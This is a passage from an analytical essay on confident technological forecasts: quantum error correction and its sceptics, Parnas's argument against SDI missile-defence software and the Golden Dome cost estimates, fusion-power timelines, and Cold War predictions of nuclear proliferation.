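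The code also handles the small errors that worried Landauer, because the comparison turns a continuous error into a yes-or-no error. Suppose that noise gives a qubit a flipped part of amplitude 0.1. After the comparison, there is a 99% chance that the state is exactly as it was before the noise, and a 1% chance that the qubit is fully flipped, in which case the code repairs it.

### The threshold

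After Shor's nine-qubit error-correcting code appeared, Haroche and Raimond raised a better objection to it than no-cloning. They pointed out that coherence is lost when a detector misses an error, and that imperfect correcting operations add errors of their own. Nine qubits do go wrong more often than one, and comparing them to find errors requires still more operations. Haroche and Raimond expected such codes to become "exceedingly difficult" beyond a few gates.

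Several groups answered this objection in the late 1990s by proving the threshold theorem. If the error rate of the physical parts is below a threshold, and errors on different qubits are close enough to independent, adding qubits removes errors faster than it introduces them. The encoded, or logical, qubit can then be arbitrarily reliable. The introductory guide *Quantum Error Correction* (2019) describes encoding above the threshold as self-defeating.

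The size of the effect depends on the code distance *d*, the smallest number of single-qubit errors that can turn one valid encoded state into another. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors, so it takes four to mislead it. In general it takes (*d* + 1)/2, and if each has a probability proportional to *p*, then

logical error rate ≈ constant × (*p* ÷ *p*ₜₕ)^((*d* + 1)/2)

The threshold varies from code to code. *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) gives about 1% for the surface code, which lays qubits out on a grid and compares only neighbours, and describes the threshold of Shor's code as relatively low. A surface code of distance *d* uses 2*d*² − 1 physical qubits. With a threshold of 1% and a constant of 3%, the formula gives these logical error rates:

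| Code distance | Physical qubits | Physical error rate 0.5% | Physical error rate 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17 | 0.75% | 12% |
| 5 | 49 | 0.38% | 24% |
| 7 | 97 | 0.19% | 48% |

In the column for 0.5%, every step up in distance halves the error. The smallest code is worse than a bare qubit, but the larger two are better. At 2%, every step doubles the error, until the result is little better than a coin toss and the formula stops applying. Haroche and Raimond's objection is correct for the machine at 2% but not for the one at 0.5%. After the theorem, anyone who doubted that correction could keep up with noise had to argue either that *p* would stay above the threshold or that real noise violates the theorem's conditions.

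### Measurements on both sides

*Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and Collaborators, 2024) reports tests of surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a chip of superconducting qubits. The largest code used 101 qubits, of which 49 held the data, 48 checked for errors and 4 removed stray excitations. Its error rate was 0.143% per cycle of correction. Each step up in distance divided the error rate by 2.14 ± 0.02. This ratio, written Λ, is roughly the threshold error rate divided by the physical error rate (*p*ₜₕ ÷ *p*), so a value above 1 means the machine's physical error rate is below the threshold. The logical qubit kept its information for 291 microseconds, 2.4 times as long as the best physical qubit on the chip.

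The Google team then added noise on purpose. As the noise rose, the advantage of the larger codes shrank. The curves for the three distances crossed when about 20% of the comparisons showed an error, and this crossing marked the threshold.

The distance-7 experiment demonstrated a quantum memory but not yet a computer. *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026) notes that it performed no logical operations, and that the team worked out the corrections after the run instead of during it.

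The best published ratio is now much higher. Quantinuum's Helios computer holds 98 atoms in electric fields near absolute zero (Vicinanza, 2026, *Why this 98-qubit quantum computer is a big deal*). It is an ion trap, the type of hardware Haroche and Raimond had used as their example when arguing that the numbers were hopeless. *Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, October 2026) reported a Λ of about 12. Logical error rates per cycle were 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ at distance 3, 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ at distance 5 and 5 × 10⁻⁶ at distance 7. The last figure comes from only three failures in 29,000 runs of 20 cycles, so it could easily be off by a factor of two.

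Λ largely determines what a useful machine would cost. Google's team estimated that their chip's design would need 1,457 physical qubits to get one logical qubit down to an error rate of one in a million. If Λ stays at 12, the code on Helios would get there at distance 9, with 121 physical qubits. (Trapped ions are much slower, so the comparison flatters them somewhat.)

Logical operations have also begun to fail less often than physical ones. Berthusen, Lavasani and colleagues (2026), in *Experimental validation of a compact fault-tolerant architecture for trapped ions*, encoded two logical qubits in 20 physical ones on Helios. Without discarding any runs, they found that two-qubit logical operations failed 0.028% of the time, against 0.12% without encoding. But these operations belong to a restricted set that ordinary computers can simulate easily, and Berthusen and colleagues say that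 the first useful applications need error rates of 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁸, at least 280 times lower.

Another experiment on Helios shows how small the protected calculations still are. *Below-threshold execution of fault-tolerant ripple-carry addition on a trapped-ion quantum computer* (2026) reports that the encoded machine was more reliable than the unencoded one at adding numbers of up to three bits, but slightly less reliable with four bits. This comparison counts only runs in which the machine detected no error. In *A chilled processor finished a calculation in 15 minutes*, Rojas (2026) quotes Robin Blume-Kohout of Sandia National Laboratories on Quantinuum's results. Blume-Kohout thinks a scaled-up version of the machine could be reliable enough for useful work with "less than a million physical qubits".

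A separate dispute is whether any quantum computer has outdone ordinary ones. On 30 July 2026 IBM and the University of Chicago announced that a 70-qubit calculation lasting about 15 minutes met the criteria for quantum advantage, meaning that no ordinary computer could practically match it. According to *Classical sampling of verifiable graph-state quantum advantage experiments* (2026), other researchers soon computed the exact probabilities of all its outputs on ordinary computers, which took little computation because the qubits formed an open line. *Classical Simulation and Design Frontiers for IBM's Doped Clifford Sampling Experiment* (2026) records that the experimenters then changed the design to a closed ring of 64 qubits.

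### Dyakonov and the number of parameters

Mikhail Dyakonov, a theoretical physicist in Montpellier, has argued against quantum computers for a quarter of a century. His *Quantum computing* (2001) concluded that nobody would build a working device in the foreseeable future, because the precision required was "absolutely unrealistic". *Prospects for quantum computing* (2014) argued that a useful machine needs at least 1,000 qubits, so its state has about 10³⁰⁰ continuous parameters, far more than there are protons in the universe. *When will we have a quantum computer?* (2019) compared the machine to a bicycle with a thousand joints and said that engineers would "never" learn to control that many degrees of freedom.

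A 1,000-qubit computer does have about 10³⁰⁰ amplitudes, but its operators adjust qubits and pairs of qubits, not individual amplitudes. Similarly, describing every possible outcome of a row of 1,000 biased coins takes about 10³⁰⁰ probabilities, but controlling the row only requires adjusting 1,000 coins. Google's experiment is a fair test of the objection. Its three codes had 9, 25 and 49 data qubits, and therefore 512, about 34 million and about 560 trillion amplitudes. If the number of amplitudes were the obstacle, the largest code should have done worst, but it did best.

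Dyakonov has a better argument about the threshold theorem. The theorem's assumptions never hold exactly in a real machine, so he reasonably asked for a list of how precisely each one must hold, and complained that nobody had produced it. The experiments partly address this objection without the list, because they reduced errors on real, imperfect hardware, but only for codes of modest size. His forecast is undecided, since no error-corrected machine with 1,000 logical qubits exists.

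### Kalai and correlated errors

The Israeli mathematician Gil Kalai has made the most specific predictions of any sceptic. In *The Argument against Quantum Computers* (2019), he predicted that experimenters would fail in the near term to show quantum advantage on uncorrected machines or to make good error-correcting codes. He argued that there would be no advantage because ordinary computers can simulate a machine with a constant level of noise, and no good codes because a machine with low enough noise to make them would already show an advantage.

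The results from Google and Quantinuum make the prediction about codes look wrong, but the prediction about quantum advantage has done better. Kalai points out that improved classical algorithms largely refuted the first claims of advantage, made in 2019 and 2020, though he acknowledges that the same groups and others have since made much stronger ones. He also doubts the data and sees no conclusive evidence that anyone can yet run even a fairly modest 20-qubit benchmark.

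His other argument, first made in *How Quantum Computers Can Fail* (2006), concerns the threshold theorem's requirement that errors be nearly independent. In this case the optimists have the theorem, and the sceptic disputes the bridging premise that errors in real machines meet this requirement. *The Role of Correlated Noise in Quantum Computing* (2011) judged his objections less precise than some others but very valuable for understanding noise.

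*The Fully Depolarizing Noise Conjecture for Entangled Physical States* (Kalai, 2026) presents the current version of the objection. Kalai conjectures that whenever two physical qubits are entangled, some of the noise scrambles both at once, about as often as it would in a gate acting directly on the pair. Suppose a gate scrambles its two qubits with probability 0.005, and an experimenter entangles qubits 1 and 3 only through qubit 2, using two gates. In the standard model, noise scrambles 1 and 3 jointly only if both gates fail, which has a probability of 0.005², or 0.000025. Kalai expects a probability close to 0.005, about 200 times as high.

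If he is right, errors would hit many qubits at once. He proves this in a simple model where, for every pair of qubits, at least one fails with probability *t*, and both fail in a third of those cases. The probability that at least a quarter of the qubits fail together is then at least about 0.22*t*, however large the machine is, and added redundancy would not remove such events.

Some evidence supports his view. In Google's experiment, the logical error fell less steeply than the formula predicts as the noise decreased, and the team suspects correlated errors. They also ran a simpler code for 20 billion cycles and found six bursts that each disturbed about 30 neighbouring qubits. The team doesn't know what causes these bursts, which would stop error rates from falling much below 10⁻¹⁰.

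But the bursts came about once in three billion cycles, far too rarely for Kalai's model. Changes to the circuits had already eliminated an earlier kind that occurred every ten seconds. The results from Helios are even harder to reconcile with the model. If *t* were 0.001, roughly the error of a two-qubit operation on Helios, a quarter of the qubits should fail together at least once in about 4,500 cycles. The distance-7 code is guaranteed to correct only three errors, so it would often fail when that happened, yet it failed about once in 200,000 cycles. This comparison is rough because Kalai offers the model as an illustration and does not give a value of *t* for any machine.

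Kalai considers the conjecture open and proposes a direct test that needs only three qubits. Experimenters would entangle the outer two through the middle one, repeat the procedure on 16 different inputs, and estimate how often noise scrambles both outer qubits at once. With the gates in his example, a result near 0.000025 would be strong evidence against his conjecture, and one near 0.005 would support it. One critic told him that few people would bother to run the test because they think the conjecture is so unlikely, and Kalai called this a fair assessment. Someone should still run it, because a three-qubit experiment costs very little compared with the machines that companies are planning.

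## Missile defence software that could never be trusted

On 28 June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), called "Star Wars" by its critics, a programme to shoot down nuclear missiles. He sent eight short essays with his resignation letter, arguing that nobody could ever trust the software SDI needed. Parnas argued that a missile defence could not be adequately tested before a real war, whereas physicists could test Kalai's objection to quantum computers with three qubits.

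In 1983, President Reagan asked scientists for a way to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". Parnas had spent more than eight years on software for military aircraft and did not oppose weapons research. The New York Times (1985) reported that he was still a consultant to the Navy.

In the essays he published as *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (1985), Parnas sometimes wrote that such a system could not be built. His main conclusion was narrower, that "we will never be able to believe, with any confidence, that we have succeeded". A defence that worked in its first war would disprove this only if somebody had good grounds beforehand for expecting it to work.

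### Why Parnas thought testing would fail

Parnas began by contrasting software with older kinds of engineering. A bridge that holds 10 tonnes and 12 tonnes will also hold 11, because a small change in load causes only a small change in the bridge. Engineers can therefore test a few cases and trust the ones in between. But in software, one changed bit can make a program behave completely differently. Testing every case is also impossible. A program whose behaviour depends on 300 yes-or-no conditions has 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Computer chips also have a huge number of states, but they consist mostly of many copies of small circuits that engineers can test exhaustively.

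Large programs therefore become reliable through use. Companies release software once new errors turn up slowly enough, long before they know it is correct, and keep repairing it afterwards. Parnas recalled that programmers flew to Navy ships by helicopter, and that trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam had debugging notes on their walls.

His argument against SDI then runs as follows:

1. Nobody can specify the attack in advance. The software must tell warheads from decoys without knowing how either will behave, and the enemy can change both on the day. The designers also cannot know which of their own sensors, computers and communication links will survive.
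2. Nobody can test the system under realistic conditions.
3. Nobody can repair it in use, because the battle would be too short for programmers to find and correct errors.
4. Large software has always needed realistic testing and repair before it became reliable.
5. So nobody could have good grounds for trusting this software when it was first needed.

Some writers now make a similar argument about AI that must be safe on the first critical attempt.

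Step 4 generalises from experience, as the Paris Academy's case against circle squarers did, but Parnas could also explain the pattern. The Space Shuttle is a hard case for this generalisation. The timing fault that Parnas mentioned stopped the launch of its first orbital flight in April 1981. The Shuttle flew two days later with a crew aboard, and the software worked. Complicated software can therefore succeed on its first real use. But the Shuttle's programmers knew the physics of the flight, had no enemy trying to mislead the computers, and could postpone the launch when something went wrong.

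### Proofs, languages and AI

Parnas doubted that formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, could replace testing. The proofs he had seen covered programs of well under 500 lines that did neatly defined mathematical tasks. In 20 years he had seen only one attempt to prove that a program would still give the right answer after a hardware failure, and it relied on extremely unrealistic assumptions. *Computing for SDI* (1985), a draft apparently by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, objected that no law of computer science prevents people from verifying even the most complex programs. That is true, but Parnas had not claimed that verification was impossible in principle.

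He also had a more basic objection, that a proof can show only that a program does what its specification requires. If the specification describes the wrong decoys, even a perfectly verified program will shoot at the wrong objects. This objection has lasted much better than the one about size. In 2009 researchers in Australia completed a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which has about 8,700 lines of code, but nobody has found a way to write a correct specification of an attack that the enemy has not yet designed.

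Parnas expected little from better programming languages. The first ones had helped enormously by freeing programmers from the details of the machine, and he thought later ones could not repeat that gain. Since 1977 he had been leading an attempt to rebuild a Navy program with the best available methods. He found that the lack of a good language was not a major problem, and that the methods reduced errors without eliminating them. The project was supposed to take two to four years and was still going after eight. "Automatic programming", in which a person writes the specification and a computer produces the program, again required a specification that nobody could supply.

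The AI available in 1985 consisted largely of expert systems, programs that followed rules of thumb collected from human specialists. Parnas found such rules inconsistent and incomplete. Developers added another rule whenever the program got a case wrong, and he wrote that "One never knows when the program will fail". He also doubted that any human could reliably tell a warhead from a decoy in flight, so there might be no specialist to copy. Modern AI systems learn from data instead of a specialist's rules, so that part of his case is out of date. But they would still have to learn from simulated attacks or from tests with American decoys, and an enemy's decoys might look different.

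### The reply from the panel he left

The rest of the panel reported in December 1985, in the Eastport Study Group's *Summer Study 1985*, that the software was within reach of technology that could be developed "within the next several years". Richard Lipton, a member of the panel, later wrote about how engineers get around impossibility proofs.

It nevertheless agreed with Parnas that the software would contain errors, that a full-scale test was impossible short of war, and that none of verification, automatic programming or AI would be enough on its own. It also judged that the contractor designs it had seen were not feasible, because they needed overly sophisticated software that nobody could test adequately.

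The panel disputed Parnas's bridging premise. His argument is strongest if the defence has to work as one tightly coordinated system, and the panel thought it didn't have to. It proposed small battle groups of sensor and weapon satellites that would choose targets mainly from their own data. Some groups would waste shots on missiles that other groups were already attacking, but preliminary simulations suggested the defence would need only about 20% more shots than with perfect coordination.

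In return, the designers could test one group and infer how the whole would perform. The panel pointed out that the United States already trusted its own nuclear missiles on this basis. If 16 of 20 test missiles hit their targets, planners expect about 80% of such missiles to do so in a war, because one missile's failure does not normally cause another's.

In his essays, Parnas accepted that software can survive the failure of some of its parts. But he had seen this succeed only when the likely failures were known from experience, the parts failed rarely and independently, the system had spare capacity, and it could miss a deadline without lasting harm. He thought SDI met none of these conditions.

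Independence matters most for the panel's proposal. Suppose a defence has 100 battle groups, each with an 80% chance of working. If the groups fail independently, the chance that fewer than 60 will work is about one in a million. Now suppose there is also a 5% chance that all the groups share a flaw, such as a wrong assumption about decoys, that would make them all fail in a real attack. The chance of total failure is then at least 5%, however many groups are added. Kalai's objection to quantum error correction also depends on parts failing together.

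The panel hoped to reduce this risk by having different companies build different groups. That would help against programming mistakes, but much less against a decoy that none of the companies had imagined. The panel also wanted to keep one form of wide coordination, to stop too many warheads from reaching any single area, and admitted that this would be difficult to test directly. Its design would have made the software simpler and easier to test, but it left the first step of Parnas's argument largely unanswered.

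Parnas and Charles Seitz, who had put the panel's report together, also debated the question in public. Bowyer (2002) built teaching material on safety-critical software around their presentations.

### How reliable is reliable enough

Parnas did not calculate how often the software would fail or say what failure rate would be acceptable. His argument is therefore qualitative, although he knew the subject extremely well. Lin (1985) was more tentative in *The Development of Software for Ballistic-Missile Defense*, suggesting that reliable software for such a defence "may be impossible".

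A simple calculation supports Parnas on testing. If a system passes *n* independent, realistic tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that

failure rate < 3 ÷ *n* (approximately)

Showing that the system fails less than 1% of the time would therefore take about 300 successful tests. With no realistic tests, the formula sets no limit on the failure rate, so testing would give no grounds for confidence. This does not show that the system would probably fail.

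The acceptable failure rate depends on what the defence is for. If an enemy launches 10,000 warheads and the defence stops 95% of them, 500 get through. That would be a catastrophe, and nuclear weapons would be far from obsolete. The Eastport panel had the more modest aim of ensuring that no Soviet planner could be reasonably assured of a successful attack. A defence that stopped 95% of warheads might well achieve that, and so might one that the Soviet Union merely feared would work. Part of the dispute was therefore about the goal. Parnas was right to hold the programme to the president's stated goal, because the public was paying for it in the hope of achieving that goal.

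### From SDI to Golden Dome

The Clinton administration ended SDI in 1993 and redirected the organisation that ran it to defence against shorter-range missiles. The Cold War was over, and nobody had deployed the system Parnas criticised. According to a May 2026 article on the defence news site TWZ, technical challenges and high costs had held back the planned orbital weapons in particular. The programme's end is therefore weak evidence for his argument about software.

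The United States later deployed a much smaller system, with interceptors in Alaska and California, to stop a few missiles from a country such as North Korea. It has hit its target in a little over half of roughly 20 intercept tests since 1999. That is a poor record for tests planned in advance, but tests against a single target are weak evidence of how software would handle thousands of objects at once.

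In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against missile attacks of every kind, including those by Russia and China, in a programme now called Golden Dome. He said it would cost $175 billion and be complete in three years, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *CBO Estimates Golden Dome at $1.2 Trillion, Space-Based Interceptors Biggest Cost* (2026). General Michael Guetlein, who runs the programme, now puts the cost at $185 billion.

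The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimated in *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) that a system broadly meeting the president's order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. Each layer of CBO's design could operate independently if it lost contact with national command, much as the Eastport panel had wanted for its battle groups.

More than 60% of the money would go to 7,800 interceptors in orbit, which could engage only ten missiles at a time. CBO's explanation, quoted by TWZ, is that an interceptor must reach a missile during the three to five minutes when the missile's engines are burning, so it has to be nearby at launch, but a satellite in low orbit cannot stay above one place. To keep 20 interceptors within reach of a launch site at all times, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles, the United States would need 7,800 in orbit, or 390 for every one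 in range. The Eastport panel had assumed a longer range, which would put about one weapon platform in 40 within reach. Air resistance would also bring each satellite down after about five years.

Defending against 100 missiles launched together from the same region would take ten times as many satellites. At CBO's average price of $22 million,

78,000 × $22 million ≈ $1.7 trillion

and the government would have to spend this again every five years unless the price fell. Even this may be optimistic. Wilkins (2026), in *There’s Not Enough Money in the World for Trump’s Golden Dome*, cites a panel of the American Physical Society as finding that stopping a single newer solid-fuel missile could take at least 1,600 interceptors, about twice CBO's figure.

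Defense One's *Golden Dome plan would cost $1.2 trillion, CBO finds* (2026) quotes Todd Harrison, a defence analyst at the American Enterprise Institute, who says prototypes cannot show whether the interceptors will scale up, because that depends on orbital mechanics. Harrison thinks $185 billion would buy only an incremental improvement on present defences. Guetlein replies that outside analysts are "not estimating what I'm building", and that he will not put these interceptors into production unless they are affordable. His reply is hard to assess because, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), the Pentagon has refused CBO's requests for briefings.

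In September 2026 Guetlein said the programme was prioritising attacks by rogue states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders. This is a much smaller task than the president's order described. Parnas's argument also applies less strongly to it, since a few missiles of a known type are easier to specify and to simulate in a test.

The Pentagon aims to have a first version of Golden Dome working by summer 2028 and the full system by 2035. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that the command-and-control software has been through several tests. The deputy director, Marcia Holmes, said it "passed with flying colors", but the programme has released few details. Contractors are due to begin flight tests of the space interceptors in 2027, when they must show they can send one to a designated location in space.

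None of this refutes or confirms Parnas's view, because no country has built a defence against a full-scale nuclear attack. He forecast that 20 more years of research would not enable him to build the system, and that has held for 40 years, though the United States stopped trying after eight. Refuting his main claim would require showing how to justify trust in such a system before the first attack, and good results against targets that the testers chose would not be enough.

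## Fusion power and the spread of nuclear weapons, two things declared inevitable

Long before the argument over missile defence, experts confidently predicted that power stations would run on fusion, the joining of light nuclei, within a few decades, and that many more countries would build nuclear weapons. They were right that both were feasible. But seventy years later, no power station runs on fusion, and nine states have nuclear weapons, fewer than the 15 to 25 that President Kennedy feared for the 1970s.

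### Two decades from 1955

Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy programme, presided over the first United Nations conference on the peaceful uses of atomic energy, held in Geneva in August 1955. In his opening address, he predicted that someone would find a way to release fusion energy in a controlled manner "within the next two decades" (excerpted in IAEA, 2008). He said that nothing in basic scientific knowledge showed this to be impossible, and that less than fifteen years had passed since Fermi's first reactor.

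The hydrogen bomb already released energy by fusion, so Bhabha had a working example of the process, which cold fusion never had. But his comparison with Fermi's reactor was misleading. Fermi needed only four years after the discovery of fission to build it because slow neutrons split uranium at room temperature. Fusion fuel has to be hotter than 100 million degrees, and no solid container can hold it.

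TIME's *The Atomic Future* called the forecast a bold prophecy and reported that it caused more of a stir than any other talk in the conference's first week. According to the trade magazine Modern Power Systems, reporters at the next conference asked Bhabha how long fusion would take now, and he answered, "Twenty minus two." The conferences were three years apart, so either Bhabha miscounted or the anecdote is slightly inaccurate.

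In early 1958 John Cockcroft, a leader of British atomic research, told the press he was "90 per cent certain" that a British machine called Zeta had achieved fusion. Newspapers announced a man-made sun, but within months his colleagues found that the neutrons taken as evidence of fusion came from another process. That September, Cockcroft agreed with a colleague that it might well take ten years to get as much energy out of fusion as went in. After that, he said, it would probably take at least another ten to learn whether an economic power station was practicable. Edward Teller, a designer of the hydrogen bomb, expected it to take longer, but thought people could exploit fusion before 2000. In a memo that September, an IAEA official wrote that industrial fusion was "very far away", if any of the existing approaches would work at all.

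### What Lawson's target left out

In 1955, the year of Bhabha's speech, the British engineer John Lawson worked out what a fusion reactor must achieve, and he published the result in 1957. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) reviews his criterion, which relates the fuel's density, temperature and confinement time to the energy it yields. Confinement time measures how slowly the hot fuel loses its heat.

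The easiest fuel is an equal mixture of deuterium and tritium. Each fusion releases 17.6 MeV. A neutron carries most of this out of the gas, and a helium nucleus keeps 3.5 MeV inside. To stay hot without outside help, the gas must gain heat from the helium at least as fast as it loses heat. For *n* nuclei per cubic metre at temperature *T*, measured in units of energy,

heat gained = (*n*/2)² × *R* × 3.5 MeV

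heat lost = 3*nT* ÷ τ

where *R* measures how readily the nuclei fuse at that temperature. The gas therefore stays hot if

*n*τ ≥ 12*T* ÷ (*R* × 3.5 MeV)

At 15,000 electron volts (15 keV), or about 170 million degrees, *R* is roughly 2.7 × 10⁻²² cubic metres per second, so *n*τ must reach about 1.9 × 10²⁰. Multiplying *n*τ by the temperature in keV gives a target of about 3 × 10²¹ for the "triple product" of density, temperature and confinement time. Near this temperature *R* is roughly proportional to *T*², so the target stays about the same if a machine runs somewhat hotter or cooler.

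A machine that receives outside heating needs only a fraction of the full product. That fraction is *Q* ÷ (*Q* + 5), where *Q* is the fusion energy divided by the heating energy supplied. It is one sixth at break-even, where *Q* is 1, and two thirds when *Q* is 10.

Engineers can aim for the target by using magnets to hold a thin gas of 10²⁰ nuclei per cubic metre, which must keep its heat for about two seconds. They can also use lasers to crush a pellet of fuel to around 10³¹ nuclei per cubic metre, which then has to keep its heat for only 20 trillionths of a second.

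Fusion researchers therefore had a sound quantitative argument by 1957 for how far they had to go, but to predict a date they also needed to know how fast they would progress. The machines of 1958 fell short of the target triple product by a factor of very roughly a million, or 20 doublings. Closing that gap in two decades would have meant doubling the triple product every year. The IAEA reports that it doubled every 1.8 years once researchers had the tokamak, a ring-shaped magnetic machine invented in the Soviet Union. At that rate, 20 doublings take 36 years. Nobody in the 1950s could have known the rate, which was a good reason to give a much wider range of dates.

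The doubling also stopped in the late 1990s. In 1997 the JET tokamak in England produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 24 megawatts of heating, a *Q* of 0.67, and the next step required a far larger machine.

Some defenders of fusion blame the delay on a lack of money. A 1976 US government plan projected a demonstration power plant by about 1990 with the largest budget and never with the smallest. Congress later spent less than the smallest budget in the plan. This is a fair defence of the American planners, who said their dates depended on funding, but Bhabha and Cockcroft attached no such condition to their forecasts.

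### The shot of December 2022

On 5 December 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California fired 2.05 megajoules of laser light at a target containing a fuel capsule, and fusion released 3.15 megajoules. This was the first controlled experiment to pass break-even, which Cockcroft had suggested in 1958 might take ten years. In April 2025 a shot at the same facility released 8.6 megajoules, a *Q* of about 4.

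That is still a long way from a power plant. The lasers draw roughly 300 megajoules from the grid to produce their 2 megajoules of light. If a plant turned 40% of its fusion energy into electricity, merely running its own lasers would require

*Q* = 300 ÷ (2.05 × 0.4) ≈ 370

Lasers that turned 10% of their electricity into light would reduce this to 25. A plant would also have to fire several times a second. The 2022 shot, repeated once a day, would average 36 watts of heat, less than an old light bulb gives off. Even a much higher *Q* would not guarantee commercial viability, since Wurzel and Hsu call Lawson's criterion only one of many equally important factors.

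### ITER and the private companies

The largest magnetic project is ITER, a tokamak that the European Union, China, Russia, the United States, Japan, South Korea and India are building in southern France. It should reach a *Q* of 10 but will not generate electricity. Guancha's *全球最大“人造太阳”建造有了新进展* (2026) reports that on 25 and 26 November engineers installed the seventh of ITER's nine main modules. They lowered the 1,400-tonne load between two modules already in place, with five centimetres to spare on each side. They expect to install the last two by mid-2027, and assembly is six months ahead of the schedule adopted in 2024.

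In 2006 ITER's members planned to switch the machine on in 2016. The 2024 plan delays the start of research until 2034, again ten years away, and experiments with deuterium and tritium until 2039.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, a private company in Massachusetts, has a more promising machine called SPARC. Shankland (2026), in *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, wrote in August on the company's behalf that it would start SPARC "in coming months". New superconducting magnets will give it a field of up to 12.2 tesla, against 5.3 for ITER. For plasmas that push equally hard relative to the field holding them, fusion power per cubic metre grows as the fourth power of the field, and

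(12.2 ÷ 5.3)⁴ ≈ 28

so a much smaller tokamak can reach a similar *Q*. The company designed SPARC for a *Q* above 10, which leaves a wide margin over break-even, and it has already tested 13 of the main magnets. This forecast has a much better basis than Bhabha's, because the company calculated what break-even requires and has built the part that physicists doubted most.

Its forecast for electricity is weaker. August (2026) reports in *Less Than 10 Years?* that the company has applied to connect to the grid in the 2030s. A power plant must also make its own tritium and survive years of neutron damage, and SPARC will not demonstrate either. Investors are still optimistic. World Nuclear News' *Commonwealth Fusion Systems raises a further USD1 billion* (2026) describes the latest funding round as the largest for any fusion company since the same company raised $1.8 billion in 2021.

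### Kennedy's warning and Snow's certainty

At a press conference on 21 March 1963, a reporter asked President Kennedy whether he still had any hope of a ban on nuclear tests. Kennedy answered that he was "haunted by the feeling" that "unless we are successful" there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 instead of 4, and 15 or 20 by 1975 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). He then spoke of "the possibility" that a president in the 1970s would face a world in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had the weapons. This was a conditional warning, and it becomes a claim of inevitability only when someone quotes the number 25 without the rest.

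In December 1960 the British novelist and former government scientist C. P. Snow told an audience of American scientists that without an agreement to restrain the arms race, some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years through accident, folly or madness. He called this a certainty, reasoning statistically that if enough states make enough bombs, some will explode.

Like the fusion forecasts, this argument lacks a rate. If the chance of an explosion is *p* each year, then

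chance within ten years = 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰

A yearly risk of 2% adds up to 18% over ten years and takes nearly 230 years to reach 99%. A 99% chance of an explosion within ten years requires a yearly risk of 37%, and Snow offered no evidence for a risk that high. The danger was real, however. Less than a month after his speech, a US bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which came close to exploding. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to a partial test ban in 1963, but the arms race continued and China joined it. No nuclear bomb went off in war or by accident in the ten years he gave, and none has since.

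### The estimate behind the warning

*Predicting Nuclear Proliferation* (Lavoy, 2004) traces Kennedy's figures to a secret memorandum that his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, sent him in February 1963. McNamara thought eight more states might acquire nuclear weapons by 1973, bringing the total to 12. He thought many others could follow soon after, because the cost might fall to between a half and a fifth of its 1963 level.

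US intelligence agencies also counted eight capable countries, besides France and the three major nuclear powers, in the CIA's *Likelihood and Consequences of a Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons Systems* (1963). Lavoy, writing when the countries' names were still secret, presumed they were the eight McNamara had named. The text released in 2026 lists Canada and Italy instead of McNamara's Australia and South Africa. The table below compares the Pentagon's judgements about the agencies' eight countries with what happened.

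| Country | Years needed for a first test | Motivation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 0–1 | high | tested in 1964 |
| Canada | 1–2 | very low | no weapons |
| Israel | 2–3 | moderate to high | has weapons, unacknowledged |
| Sweden | 2–3 | unclear | gave up its programme |
| West Germany | 4–5 | moderate | no weapons |
| India | 4–5 | low, but depends on China | tested in 1974 |
| Italy | 5–6 | low | no weapons |
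| Japan | 5–6 | very low, but depends on China | no weapons |

The Pentagon's estimates of capability were reasonable, but they were a poor guide to who would build a bomb. Canada could have had one sooner than any other country on the list except China, and never did. The estimates of motivation were a better guide. Adding China and Israel to the existing four nuclear powers makes six, and India makes seven if China's bomb changed its mind. By 1975 six states had nuclear weapons and India had tested a device. (The Pentagon rated Egypt's motivation as high as Israel's, but thought it would need more than ten years.)

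It is easy to choose the right column in hindsight, and eight countries make a small sample. But the agencies had said in June 1963 that political and military considerations would probably matter more than wealth or technical skill. They believed that only China had started a weapons programme and that Israel probably would. Rostow (1964), in *A Way of Thinking About Nuclear Proliferation*, likewise told the US government to study what influenced each country's decision. In 1966 the agencies named India as the only country likely to start a programme in the next several years. They thought Pakistan, Egypt and South Africa were the most likely to want weapons within a decade. Of these four countries, all but Egypt eventually built nuclear weapons.

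Some forecasters inside the government did well, but the general record is worse. Yusuf (2009), in *Predicting Proliferation*, surveyed predictions made since the start of the Cold War and found that most were too pessimistic. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, attributes this to a shared view of history that led experts to think of change mainly as past policies carried out faster or more intensively. Lavoy notes that as late as 1982, an American intelligence estimate discussed the further spread of nuclear weapons in a tone "more of when rather than if".

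### Why so few countries built the bomb

The nine states with nuclear weapons are the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six weapons and then dismantled them. Fusion forecasters misjudged how hard a technical problem was, whereas the people who predicted 20 or more nuclear states were roughly right about countries' ability to build the weapons but wrong about how many would choose to.

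Cost explains little of this. The agencies estimated that a minimal programme would cost $140 million to $180 million up to the first test. Canada, West Germany and Japan could easily have paid that, and much poorer countries such as Pakistan and North Korea later paid for weapons programmes. Large arsenals with modern missiles cost far more, which may have discouraged countries that wanted more than a token force. Export controls don't explain why industrial countries held back either, because those countries could make most of the equipment themselves. The controls matter more for countries that have to buy it abroad.

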